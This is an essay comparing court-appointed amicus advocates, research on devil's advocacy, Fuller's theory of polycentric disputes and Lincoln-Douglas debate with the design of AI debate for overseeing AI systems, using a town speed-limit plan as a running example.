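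Sunstein and colleagues found that people who rate a single case on a fixed scale tend to place it near the middle, which makes serious and trivial cases look more alike than they are. Comparing several cases reduces this problem, but someone has to choose the comparisons, and a town that compared its road with five dangerous ones would make its own look safe. Discussion also polarized the mock juries' ratings, so an upper limit on the scale doesn't prevent this effect.

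Some of the agreement may come from the scale. With only seven possible scores, two people can both choose a five while wanting very different punishments. The formula that converts a five into dollars then settles a question of value that the jurors never discussed. Similarly, a judge who rates the case for a lower speed limit as 6 out of 8 hasn't said whether the limit should be 30 or 40 kilometres an hour.

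## Court-appointed advocates for positions no party will defend

Even a position that is hard to argue usually has an advocate. Adversarial procedure depends on this, and it breaks down when the parties agree. Suppose a prisoner loses an appeal about the length of his sentence and takes the case to the US Supreme Court, where the government concedes that he is right. Lawyers for both sides then ask the justices to reverse the lower court, and nobody defends its ruling.

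American judges generally rely on the parties to choose the issues and make the arguments, a principle called party presentation. Coale (2024) notes in *A Common Law for the Age of Amici* that this principle assumes the parties will put forward the best available arguments. When the parties agree, the Supreme Court often appoints a lawyer to argue the position neither will defend. This is probably the closest thing in law to assigning a position to an AI debater, because the lawyer has no client and need not believe in the position.

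### How the Supreme Court fills the gap

Until 1954 the court decided such cases after hearing only one side. Goldman's *Should the Supreme Court Stop Inviting Amici Curiae* (2011) mentions 45 cases between 1870 and 1880 in which no opposing lawyer appeared.

A divorce case changed the practice. Elizabeth Granville-Smith sued her husband for divorce in the US Virgin Islands, where divorce law was more relaxed than in New York. He wanted the divorce too, so when the lower courts refused it, both spouses asked the Supreme Court to reverse. Chief Justice Earl Warren had already complained that an earlier case of this kind was "cooperative if not 'rigged'". The court invited Erwin Griswold, the dean of Harvard Law School, to defend the refusal, and then upheld it by five votes to three.

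Griswold was an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), someone who presents argument to a court without being a party to the case. In its invitation, the court usually asks the lawyer to write a brief and argue "in support of the judgment below". The lawyer must defend the lower court's result but can give different reasons for it.

The justices can choose whomever they like. Griswold had written about divorce law, and he was also a friend and former student of Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had encouraged the idea. Just over half of the 43 lawyers Goldman studied had clerked for the justices. The law professor Katherine Shaw, who reviewed 59 invitations in 2016, told the New York Times that the court was "sort of anointing chosen individuals". According to Law & Crime, she found that nearly all the recent invitations had gone to former clerks, and that women and minorities were underrepresented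 even compared with their share of the lawyers who appear before the court.

Goldman has no doubt that these lawyers did the job superbly. But people with the same training may overlook the same arguments, and this could be worse in AI debate, where one model often argues both sides.

### Confessions without warnings

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court required police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Congress responded in 1968 with a law that let federal courts admit voluntary confessions even if police had not given the warnings. In 1999 an appeals court applied that law to Charles Dickerson's case. When he took the case to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department agreed with him that Congress could not override *Miranda*, so no party defended the law.

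The Supreme Court appointed Paul Cassell, a law professor at the University of Utah. Cassell had persuaded the appeals court to apply the law in the first place, so he was defending his own victory (Cassell, 2001). He argued that the warnings were a precaution the Court had devised, not a requirement of the Constitution, so Congress could replace them. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000). According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the majority held that *Miranda* had established a constitutional rule, and declined to overrule it.

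Cassell complained that the opinion had skipped the critical issues. Two justices took his side, but nobody recorded their views beforehand, so we can't tell whether he persuaded them. Still, without him, nobody at the hearing would have defended a position that the appeals court and two justices accepted.

### A state that changed sides

Richard Glossip was on death row in Oklahoma, convicted of arranging the 1997 murder of his employer, Barry Van Treese. The only direct evidence against him came from Justin Sneed, who had beaten Van Treese to death and said Glossip had asked him to do it. Years later, jail records and a prosecutor's notes convinced Oklahoma's attorney general that Sneed had lied at trial about why he was taking lithium, a psychiatric drug, and that the prosecutor had known. The attorney general supported a new trial, but Oklahoma's highest criminal court refused to grant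 one. When Glossip appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, the state sided with him.

The court appointed Christopher Michel, a lawyer in private practice, to defend the refusal. According to the opinions in the Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), he argued that the state court had relied on Oklahoma's own procedural rules, which the Supreme Court had no power to review. He also argued that the words "Dr Trumpet?" in the prosecutor's notes didn't show she knew that a jail psychiatrist called Dr Trombka had treated Sneed. Finally, he said exposing the lie would have made little difference, because the jury already knew Sneed had lied to the police and killed a man.

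The majority rejected all three arguments and ordered a new trial. It answered the last by saying that if Sneed's credibility was already so poor, no reasonable jury could have convicted Glossip on his word. It also observed that Michel "largely abandons" the state court's reasoning. He may have found a better case for the result, but the hearing then tested his reasons more than those of the court he was defending. The Intercept (2024) had pointed out that Michel once clerked for Chief Justice John Roberts and for Brett Kavanaugh, now also a justice, but both voted against his position.

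Glossip also had sincere opponents. Van Treese's family filed the only brief asking the Supreme Court not to hear the case, and later said the notes merely recorded questions Glossip's own lawyers had put to Sneed. The court refused to let the family, represented by Paul Cassell, take part in the oral argument. The majority said that the family's account relied on material outside the record and would not have changed the result. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, accused the parties of colluding to keep that material out. He wanted a hearing at which the family could present its evidence, although the family hadn't asked for one and Michel had conceded that none was needed.

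An advocate who arrives this late has to work mainly with evidence that the parties collected. In the experiments by Block and colleagues, an opponent was most useful when they had a clue to what the other side was hiding. An AI debater assigned to challenge an agreed position would also need its own access to the evidence. Otherwise, it could only criticise what the others had chosen to show.

### Advice instead of opposition

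In February 2025 the Justice Department asked a federal judge, Dale Ho, to drop its corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. The department wanted to keep the right to bring the charges again, and Adams agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Adams Judge Taps Lawyer to Review DOJ Move to Drop Charges* (2025) reports Ho's view that no one had tested the government's position. Ho appointed Paul Clement, a former chief advocate for the government at the Supreme Court, who had argued for Oklahoma in *Glossip*.

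Ho asked Clement open questions rather than telling him which side to take. According to emptywheel's *Dale Ho Brings in the Conservative Cavalry* (2025), the questions included what legal standard applied, whether Ho could look beyond the government's own motion, and when a dismissal should rule out new charges. Just Security described Clement as representing the opposing side, but AP said Ho had appointed him to give neutral advice.

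Clement advised Ho to dismiss the case but bar prosecutors from reviving it. In a passage of his brief quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Paul Clement Recommends Dismissing the Eric Adams Charges*, he wrote that the government's filings suggested prosecutors had brought the case in bad faith, while other public information suggested the government was dropping it in bad faith. A judge could hardly settle that dispute, he argued, but didn't need to, because neither account justified leaving Adams under threat of new charges. Ho dismissed the case in April 2025 and barred the government from bringing the charges again.

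A lawyer with orders to oppose the government would probably have argued for continuing the prosecution. Clement was free to recommend an outcome the government had not requested, but this left the case for continuing without a court-appointed advocate. An AI system advising on the speed limit would face the same trade-off. If it could choose its own answer, it might suggest 30 kilometres an hour near the school and 50 elsewhere, but then perhaps nobody would make the strongest case for keeping 50 everywhere.

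### How often the court appoints someone, and who wins

Goldman counted 43 appointments from 1954 to 2011, about two every three terms. Shaw later estimated one or two a term, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court. Morrison (2021) says in *To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question* that in almost every one of the previous dozen terms, the court had appointed an amicus because the parties agreed.

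The Supreme Court doesn't always appoint an advocate for a position no party will defend. Vladeck's *Why Did the Court Deny Lovelace v. Lee?* describes a case in which the Trump administration stopped defending federal rules that the government had successfully defended in a lower court. The Supreme Court set aside the lower court's decision and sent the case back for reconsideration, as the administration had recommended.

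Nobody seems to have published an overall win rate for appointed advocates. Cassell and Michel lost, and so did the amicus who argued in 2012 that a tax statute barred a challenge to the Affordable Care Act. Griswold won, as did the amicus in *Beckles v. United States* (2017), who persuaded the court that federal sentencing guidelines could not be unconstitutionally vague.

A win rate would be hard to interpret. The government has often given up the position after winning with it, which suggests that many of these positions are weak. Suppose one in five abandoned positions is right. The appointed advocates would then win 20 per cent of the time before a court that always decided correctly, and a rate of 50 per cent would mean they were often persuading the court to decide wrongly.

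### Whether courts create the dispute

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only real "cases" and "controversies". Goldman argues that appointing an amicus can let the Supreme Court answer a question the parties chose not to contest, which makes the justices look as if they are setting their own agenda. He accepts the practice for questions the parties have no right to settle between themselves, such as whether the court has the power to hear the case. But he concludes that 15 of the 43 appointments were probably ill-advised.

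In 2008 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Michael Greenlaw, whose sentence an appeals court had increased without the government requesting it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked what business a court had raising an issue that the lawyers had left out. The lawyer she was questioning represented neither party. The Supreme Court had invited him to defend the increase, so it too had brought in an argument that the parties had not made.

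Morrison defends most appointments because an amicus costs little and the agreement between the parties may harm people who aren't in court. In one case, the government agreed that a lawyer who won disability benefits for a client could charge more than the lower court had allowed. The extra money would come out of the client's benefits, and no party was arguing for the client. If the court refuses to decide a case, the lower court's ruling might stand, which can be unfair to someone who has persuaded the government that the ruling was wrong. A later administration may also change the government's position again.

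Morrison is more doubtful when both parties say that a federal law is unconstitutional. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the government agreed with a law firm that Congress had wrongly limited the president's power to fire the bureau's director. The amicus appointed to defend the limits urged the court not to decide the question. Morrison agreed, because a president could create a real dispute by firing the director. The court decided it anyway and struck down the limits.

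The constitutional objection doesn't apply to a town that uses AI debate, because the town doesn't have to wait for a real dispute. The worry about the agenda still applies, because whoever decides which points of agreement get an opponent also decides which ones look open to question. If the council and the residents' association both want a speed limit of 30, an assigned debater could speak for bus passengers from the next village, who weren't at the meeting. But the debater could also make a sensible agreement look controversial.

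### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether someone assigned to disagree does as much good as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

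The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, rather than consider the case more widely. In a later experiment by Nemeth and her colleagues, some participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any devil's advocate, even one who really held the assigned view. If this applies in court, Cassell's sincerity may have counted for less once he had an official role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

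Assigned dissent may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that past research also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which two opposing proposals compete, over relying on an expert without conflict. AI debate is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy.

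These findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared assigned dissent with no dissent, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. Nemeth's participants also thought they were deliberating with equals, whereas a judge expects advocates to take sides. In the 1972 tavern-brawl study, advocates reduced the effect of students' expectations even though the students knew each one had a role. I therefore expect assigned AI debaters to help a judge somewhat, but less than a real disagreement would.

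Researchers could test this by giving all the judges the same transcripts, but telling some that the debaters were assigned their sides and others that the debaters chose them. The effect might not show up in the verdicts, so the judges should also list their thoughts, as Nemeth's participants did. Whether an AI model can sincerely hold a view is a separate question, and human debaters sometimes come to believe the side they were given.

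A lawyer appointed by the Supreme Court usually defends a conclusion that other judges have already reached after hearing both sides. An AI debate that automatically supplies an opponent for every answer lacks this filter, so it might produce a polished case for something that no informed person believes. One remedy would be to ask panel members privately for their views before the debate, and assign a debater only to positions that at least one of them holds.

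## Fuller's polycentric disputes and the limits of adjudication

A court can appoint an advocate for an abandoned position only if it knows what the position is, and in some disputes nobody can say in advance what the two sides are. Lon Fuller, the legal philosopher whose claim about adversarial presentation was tested in the tavern-brawl experiment, argued that such disputes don't belong in court, however good the lawyers are. Much of his reasoning applies to any procedure in which two sides argue before a judge, including AI debate.

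### The argument

*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) starts with how people take part in decisions that affect them. They vote in elections and negotiate contracts. In adjudication, they are guaranteed a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Fuller thinks this guarantee, rather than the presence of an impartial judge, defines adjudication. A judge at a livestock fair must also be impartial, but needn't listen to the farmers. Voters needn't listen to campaign speeches either, but a judge in court must listen to the lawyers' arguments.

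The guarantee also means that a judge has to defend a ruling on general grounds. The litigants could influence the ruling only by giving reasons, so their participation would be a farce if the ruling made no pretence of being rational. A farmer who swaps spare potatoes for onions, by contrast, can defend the deal by saying that it suited both parties.

People can argue effectively only if they know what they are arguing about. Fuller says in *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator's Role* that a wise arbitrator tells the parties, usually towards the end of a hearing, which of their arguments are causing difficulty. He thought a silent judge could damage the parties' right to be heard as badly as one who decides too early.

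Fuller calls a dispute polycentric, or "many centered", if its parts are so interdependent that settling one changes the right answer to the others. He took the idea from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and compared such a dispute to a spider's web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard may snap some strands and produce a different pattern. Each possible ruling in a polycentric dispute likewise raises different issues and may affect different people. The parties can still speak, but they have no settled issue to address, so their right to present arguments loses its meaning.

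### Dividing the Timken paintings

Fuller's main example is the will of a woman named Timken, which left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum in New York and the National Gallery in Washington "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which painting. When the judge remarked on the difficulty, a lawyer for one museum said, "We are good friends. We will work it out somehow or other."

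The difficulty is that a museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Suppose there are only four paintings, two French (the Renoir and the Cézanne) and two American (the Bellows and a Winslow Homer). Each museum wants both kinds and gains little from a second painting of either. These invented scores show what each combination is worth to each museum.

| | One French | Two French | One American | Two American | One of each |
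|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Gallery | 10 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| Metropolitan | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

A judge who considers each painting separately will give both French paintings to the Gallery, which values each at 10 against the Metropolitan's 8. The judge will give both American paintings to the Metropolitan for the same reason. The shares are equal, at 12 points each, and every ruling seems correct. But if each museum had received one painting of each kind, each would have had 18 points.

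The lawyers couldn't easily have prevented this. The Renoir adds 10 points to the Gallery's share if the Metropolitan gets the Cézanne, but only 2 if the Gallery gets the Cézanne, so the Gallery's lawyer can't say how strong her claim to the Renoir is until the judge has ruled on the Cézanne. The Metropolitan's lawyer has the same problem. With twenty paintings, there would be 184,756 ways to give ten to each museum.

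In this example, the judge could avoid the mistake by reconsidering what each museum needs after every ruling. Once the Gallery has the Renoir, the Cézanne is worth more to the Metropolitan. But this wouldn't work if there were also matching portraits of a husband and wife, which the Gallery valued at 6 points each, while the Metropolitan valued one alone at 4 but the pair at 20. The judge would give the first portrait to the Gallery, by 6 points to 4, and then the second by the same margin. The Gallery would end up with both portraits, worth 12 points to it, although they would be worth 20 to the Metropolitan, which could have given up other paintings in return.

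Fuller thought any judge would be tempted to mediate or to use the old solution for brothers sharing an inheritance, in which the elder divides and the younger chooses. With the original four paintings, the Metropolitan would make two piles it considered equal, each with one French and one American painting. Both museums would have 18 points whichever pile the Gallery chose, and neither would have to prove a claim to any painting.

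### Wages, railway crossings and matters of degree

Fuller also imagines a socialist government that asks courts to set all wages and prices. He thinks the effects of each price on others would be a more fundamental problem than the courts' slowness. A higher price for aluminium changes the demand for steel, plastics and wood, and each of those changes has further effects. A rise of three cents a pound may affect different people from a rise of four, so the court can't identify everyone with a right to be heard until it knows what it will decide. AI debaters could remove the delay, but they couldn't identify those people in advance either.

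A case can also look like an ordinary dispute between two parties and still be polycentric. Suppose someone injured at a railway crossing sues, and the court rules that the railway was negligent not to build an underpass there. If nothing distinguishes this crossing from the others on the line, the railway may have to build underpasses everywhere. Fuller points out that building them might kill more workers than the number of people the underpasses would save. Yet the court heard only from the injured person and the railway, not from the workers.

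Fuller accepted that almost every case has some hidden complexity of this kind. He thought courts should stay out only when it predominates, but he did not say how to tell when it does.

### Courts that took on linked problems

Fuller circulated the first version of his argument at Harvard in 1957. Lawyers discussed it for years before it was published, and his critics had access to drafts. Allison (1994) argues in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller recognised, at least in cases about public administration. If so, and if courts handle many of them tolerably well, polycentricity can't mark the boundary of what courts should do. Fuller could reply that he never claimed a sharp boundary. That would protect his theory from the counterexamples but make it less useful for deciding whether a particular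 case belongs in court.

Fuller described how courts can cope with some hidden complexity. If judges interpret precedents flexibly, a later court can decide that the underpass ruling covers only busy crossings, and another can make an exception where blasting is dangerous. The law then adjusts as successive cases reveal complications. This depends on someone bringing the later cases, and it doesn't help people harmed in the meantime. AI debate would need a similar record of earlier verdicts that later judges can refine. If each judge starts afresh, no one will notice when a verdict that made sense for one road works badly as a rule for forty.

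American courts went much further in the 1960s and 1970s, when judges began supervising the reform of schools, prisons and mental hospitals. *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976) contrasts these cases with the traditional lawsuit, in which two parties dispute a past event and the winner takes all. In the newer cases, many groups had a stake, the main question was what to do next, and the court might remain involved for years. Judges brought in experts and advisory committees, and often asked the parties to negotiate the court order that would govern the institution.

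Chayes thought courts had advantages in this work because judges are fairly independent of politics and can adapt a remedy as they gain experience with it, and because opposing parties have strong incentives to produce information. But he called his evidence impressionistic. He thought courts had done reasonably well at redrawing electoral districts, but had mixed results at best in desegregating schools and might have failed in some attempts to manage state institutions.

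In *The Forms of Justice* (1979), the law professor Owen Fiss challenged Fuller's starting point by arguing that courts exist to give meaning to public values such as equality, not just to settle disputes between individuals. On his view, a judge may have to reorganise a prison system that violates its inmates' rights, and the people affected need not all take part as long as someone adequately represents their interests. This answers Fuller's worry about the number of people affected. It answers his worry about the nature of the issue less well, because a representative also needs to know which proposal to argue against.

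Fuller had argued against giving courts such work before either Chayes or Fiss wrote. As Chayes reports the argument, courts earn moral authority by deciding ordinary cases and draw on it when they do this other work. They can do a little of it, but too much will use up that authority. Chayes's own description offers a stronger defence of Fuller. The judges managed these cases largely by encouraging negotiation and supervising the results, which is close to what Fuller expected a judge to do with the Timken paintings. Their record shows that courts can handle polycentric problems, but not that they can do it by hearing two opposing arguments and choosing one.

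### A town plan before two AI debaters

Fuller's claim about rights doesn't apply to AI debaters, which have no stake in the outcome and lose nothing if their arguments are irrelevant. But his argument also includes a claim about reasoning, which still applies because a judge who hears arguments about one part of a plan may choose badly even if both debaters are honest.

Suppose the town can lower its speed limit, build a bus lane, or do both. The lower limit would cause queues that delay buses, but a bus lane would let the buses pass. At the present limit there are no queues, so a bus lane would only take up parking spaces. A judge who cares about safety, delay and parking might score the options like this, with the present arrangement at zero.

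| | Safety | Bus delay | Parking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit only | +5 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| Bus lane only | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Both | +5 | 0 | −4 | +1 |

If the town holds one debate on the limit and another on the bus lane, this judge should reject both measures, even though adopting them together would be better than doing nothing.

Several proposals for supervising AI rely on splitting questions into smaller ones. One is iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes. Developers break a hard question into simpler ones, put the simpler answers together, and use the result to train the model. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debate as a way of reducing a difficult question to disagreements that a limited judge can settle. Splitting works well for a mathematical proof, because one false step invalidates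 it. But a town plan may need a bad feature in order to have a good one, so a debater could attack the plan with only true statements about parking without showing that the plan is bad overall. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises the related concern that a debate can contain only accurate statements and reach the correct verdict, yet leave the judge with a slanted interpretation of the evidence.

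Some faults in a piece of work can't be found by examining its parts separately. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) considers open-ended tasks, such as analysing data, that involve many decisions with several plausible choices each. For example, an analyst shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics about different subgroups and then choose the most surprising one to study. Each calculation may be sound, so separate debates about them would miss the problem.

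Judges could split a question more safely by keeping their early verdicts provisional. Fuller describes arbitrators who must decide both whether they have the power to hear a worker's complaint and whether it is justified. The first depends on whether the contract contains a provision that the employer could have broken, and the second on whether the employer broke it, so much the same evidence bears on both. Fuller's arbitrator postpones the question of power until after hearing the whole case. The judge of a town plan could similarly reopen the verdict on the speed limit after hearing about the bus lane. This takes more of the judge's time, and the judge or the debaters still have to notice that the two choices are linked.

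Extra debaters would be easy to add and could argue for options that had no advocate, but the judge would have to follow them all, and a change to the plan might affect people nobody had thought to represent. For example, moving the bus lane to the next street would affect the shopkeepers there. Chayes recognised a similar problem in court, where the people most likely to go unrepresented are poor, weak or unorganised. He suggested that judges could refuse to proceed until the missing parties joined, or appoint someone to speak for them. An AI debate could adopt both ideas if someone checked for unrepresented interests each time the plan changed.

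Counterproposals seem more promising. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a format in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, without having to defend an assigned alternative. For a town plan, criticism alone is too easy, because every plan has drawbacks. If the critic had to offer a complete alternative, the judge would have the definite question of which plan is better. Competitive debates usually get a definite question from a single resolution, but a resolution about the speed limit alone would leave out the bus lane.

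The winning plan might still be worse than one nobody proposed, so other debaters should be able to challenge it. They would need to change several features at once. In the example above, a challenger who could change only one feature of the present arrangement would lose with either change and never reach the better plan. The number of possible plans also grows quickly, from eight with three yes-or-no choices to 1,024 with ten.

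Researchers could test these formats without knowing the right answer. They could take a plan with three yes-or-no choices and ask judges to rank all eight versions before and after the debates. One group of judges would hear a separate debate on each choice, and another would hear debates between complete plans. If the separate verdicts combined into a plan that the judges ranked near the bottom both times, splitting the question would have failed by the judges' own standards.

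### Management and contract

Fuller saw only two suitable ways to solve problems too polycentric for adjudication: managerial direction and contract. A football coach, for example, uses managerial direction. Moving one player to quarterback changes the best position for several others, so the coach considers the whole team together and can rearrange it after a bad game. An AI system could plan a town's roads in much the same way, adjusting the speed limit, bus lane and parking together.

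But a football team agrees that it wants to win, while the town's residents disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury. Whoever tells the planner how to weigh injuries against delay has already made the most important value judgment. AI debate may be more useful for choosing that weighting than for choosing the plan, since the weighting is a question two debaters can argue about. The judge should see some of the resulting plans before deciding, though, because people may not know what a weighting commits them to until they see its consequences.

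Contract suits the Timken paintings because each museum knows what it wants and can refuse a bad offer. The museums don't have to agree on which paintings are best. Drivers and bus passengers could bargain the same way, with drivers accepting a lower limit in exchange for parking elsewhere. The bargain would be less fair to passengers from the next village, who would have to live with it but had no part in it. If AI systems bargained on behalf of these groups, the members would need the power to instruct them and reject the deal.

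Some researchers have started to replace debate with something closer to mediation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models identify where they disagreed, examine the evidence together, and either agree or isolate the point that still divided them. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent after standard debate. But these questions had true answers. Two models may agree on a town plan only because they share an outlook, and unlike the museums, neither is affected by the result.

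Fuller also warned against the "rigged award," in which the parties' representatives privately agree on an outcome and ask the arbitrator to announce it as a decision. The people they represent then think someone has argued their case and lost. If two AI systems negotiate a plan for the town, the council should present it to residents as a proposal they can reject, not as the verdict of a debate.

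## Lincoln-Douglas debate and its value–criterion framework

Competitive debate avoids the shifting issues that worried Fuller by fixing one question in advance and allowing only two answers. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, an event for American high-school students, that question is about values. The event is named after Abraham Lincoln's 1858 debates with Stephen Douglas. Lincoln-Douglas debate is probably the closest human counterpart to an AI debate on a normative question, because the advocates have no clients, argue the sides they are given, and address a judge who only listens and picks a winner.

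### How a round works

The topic is a resolution, a sentence that one debater (the affirmative) defends and the other (the negative) opposes. The National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* requires that the resolution call for a value judgment and that every contestant argue both sides during a tournament. The resolution in the association's *2025 November/December Rostrum* was that the United States "ought to rewild substantial tracts of land."

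| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Affirmative presents its case | 6 |
| Negative questions affirmative | 3 |
| Negative presents its case and replies | 7 |
| Affirmative questions negative | 3 |
| Affirmative rebuttal | 4 |
| Negative rebuttal | 6 |
| Final affirmative rebuttal | 3 |

Each debater also has four minutes of preparation time to use between speeches, so a round lasts about 40 minutes. Each side speaks for 13 minutes in total, but the affirmative has only four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech before the negative speaks for another six. The philosopher R. Eric Barnes (2006), who competed as a student and later wrote a textbook on the event, asked the organisers to move a minute from the affirmative's opening speech to this rebuttal, but they haven't done so. In their beginners' textbook, *Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, Halvorson and Koshy (2013) see a slight advantage for the affirmative,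 which has the last word.

The debaters ask all the questions and the judge stays silent, like the referee in Block and colleagues' adversarial trials. The association's *Judge Instructions and Guidelines* also forbid judges to confer with one another, so when a round has several judges, they vote without deliberating. Judges must withdraw if they have coached either debater that year or have a personal relationship with one.

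### From value to contention

Each debater normally names a value, the ideal that should decide the question, and a criterion, the test for which side serves that ideal better. The contentions are the debater's arguments that their side passes the test. Halvorson and Koshy compare this to a basketball coach choosing between a tall, slow team and a short, fast one. The value is reaching the national championship, the criterion is scoring more points than the opponents, and the contentions are claims about which players shoot or steal the ball better.

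One past resolution was "A just government should provide health care to its citizens." The affirmative could choose justice as its value and use the criterion that a just government must ensure the welfare of its poorest citizens. One contention might be that people need health care before they can take part in politics. The debater has to give a reason to believe this and explain why it matters under the criterion. They might argue that poor people who can't take part in politics have no way to protect their other interests.

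In Halvorson and Koshy's example of a negative case, the value is also justice, but the criterion is freedom of choice. The contention is that a free market gives patients more choice than a government system. The affirmative could answer that the market offers choice only to people with money. If this reply succeeds, the affirmative may win even under the negative's criterion, whereas showing that the market doesn't increase choice would only remove one of the negative's arguments.

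### When the sides disagree about the standard

In this example both sides value justice but judge it by different criteria, so the judge first has to decide which criterion better captures justice. If the judge concludes that a government system would treat more poor people but leave most patients with fewer choices, each side wins under its own criterion.

The sides might instead share a criterion but not a value. In Barnes's example, the affirmative defends individual rights in the name of liberty, and the negative defends society's rights in the name of protection. Either side can propose as its criterion utilitarianism, the theory that the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being. If both accept it, the judge asks which value would produce more well-being. In the health-care debate, the judge could then compare the harm from untreated illness with the harm from restricted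 choice, without deciding whether liberty is more important than protection in itself. Here the judge uses the criterion to rank the values, whereas the negative case above used freedom of choice to explain what justice requires.

If the debaters share neither a value nor a criterion, each may prove a case by a standard the other rejects, which doesn't help the judge. In *An Introduction to the Value Premise*, Jason Baldwin suggests that debaters merge values that mean nearly the same thing, or agree to meet both standards if they are compatible. Otherwise, he says, each has to argue that its own standard is fairer or more relevant to the resolution. An affirmative that measures equality by access to treatment and a negative that measures liberty by freedom from taxation would probably have to argue over standards in this way.

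Baldwin, a former national champion, thinks these arguments should be short, to leave time for the contentions. He recommends spending no more than about twenty seconds of the opening speech on stating, defining and defending the value and criterion. That is about 6 per cent of the affirmative's six minutes, though the choice of value and criterion can determine the winner. He also thinks the negative should usually accept the affirmative's value if it is fair and relevant. This makes the round easier to judge, but lets the affirmative choose the standard on which both sides will compete.

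### What the rules ask of judges

The guidelines that Barnes attached to his 2006 letter to the National Forensic League, as the association was then called, said that judges should not let their preference for a particular value affect the decision. The league also told judges that neither side had a burden of proof and that there was no presumption in favour of existing arrangements. Judges therefore had no default verdict, unlike a criminal jury.

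The association's current *Lincoln-Douglas Debate Ballot* has judges decide which debater proved their side "more valid as a general principle". The association says judges should ignore their own opinions and arguments they would have made themselves, because debaters can't choose which side to defend. Judges should also ignore new arguments in the rebuttals. They should consider only arguments that were clear to them, so even a strong argument gets no credit if the judge can't follow it.

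A judge can follow these rules fairly easily once the debaters have agreed on a standard. But if they share neither a value nor a criterion, and defend their standards equally well, the judge still has to choose and may have only the personal preference that the rules exclude to rely on. Preferences can also enter less obviously, because a judge deciding whether freedom of choice is a good account of justice has to find some moral claims more plausible than others.

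Leagues differ in whom they ask to judge. On the national circuit, many judges are coaches or former debaters who know the jargon and can follow very fast speech. NCFCA, a Christian speech and debate league, relies on volunteers and provides them with *Debate Judge Prep Information*. The league's *Lincoln Douglas Value Judge Helps* (2025) tells them to expect arguments about definitions, which value ranks highest, and the criterion for measuring it.

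Specialist judges are more likely to notice that a debater never answered an important argument, but they may also reward a technical success that would mean nothing to anyone else. Volunteer judges are closer to the non-expert judges of AI debate, and debaters have to explain the issue to them in ordinary language. The 2006 guidelines recommended this style, with debaters speaking as they would to a community group.

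However, volunteers from one community may agree because they share an outlook, and the league may limit what they hear. Under NCFCA's *Lincoln-Douglas Value Debate Event Rules* (2026), debaters may not advocate a position that goes against the league's Foundational Beliefs. A company that barred its AI debaters from defending certain moral positions would likewise settle part of the question before the debate began. It might have good reasons, but a judge's verdict would not be evidence against the excluded positions.

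### The dispute over values and criteria

Baldwin's defence of the framework starts with the fact that debaters have little time. People can support a position because it is morally required, because it represents progress, or because it has worked before, and debaters who argue on different grounds may never answer each other. A value limits which arguments are relevant, so if the value is freedom, an argument that the resolution promotes equality is irrelevant.

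Baldwin thinks a value must also give both sides a chance to win. For the resolution "liberty is more precious than law", neither liberty nor law would be suitable, because a debater who chose liberty would only be arguing that the side defending liberty supports liberty. The standard must also be specific enough for an argument to fail it. Progress, for example, is too vague, because a debater can claim that almost any policy produces some kind of progress.

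Other coaches add that an explicit standard reduces the need for judges to intervene. Without one, debaters have to guess what the judge cares about. But some of these coaches complain that stating a value has become a formality. A debater announces that the value is justice, the judge writes it down, and nobody mentions it again. They would prefer a narrower value such as due process, with consistent application of the law by the state as the criterion.

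Limiting which considerations count can also remove the disagreement that the debate was supposed to resolve. If two debaters agree to judge the speed limit by safety alone, the delay to buses becomes irrelevant, though the town has to weigh that delay against the injuries. Halvorson and Koshy warn against a popular criterion, the protection of individual rights, for a related reason. Governments often protect some people's rights at the expense of others', and the judge can't use the criterion to decide which rights matter more.

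Barnes thinks the framework began as a misunderstanding. Debaters call their chosen value a "value premise", a term he traces to a 1967 article by Jimmie Trent. Trent used it to mean a premise about values, expressed as a complete sentence. Barnes believes debaters later took it to mean a value on which to base an argument.

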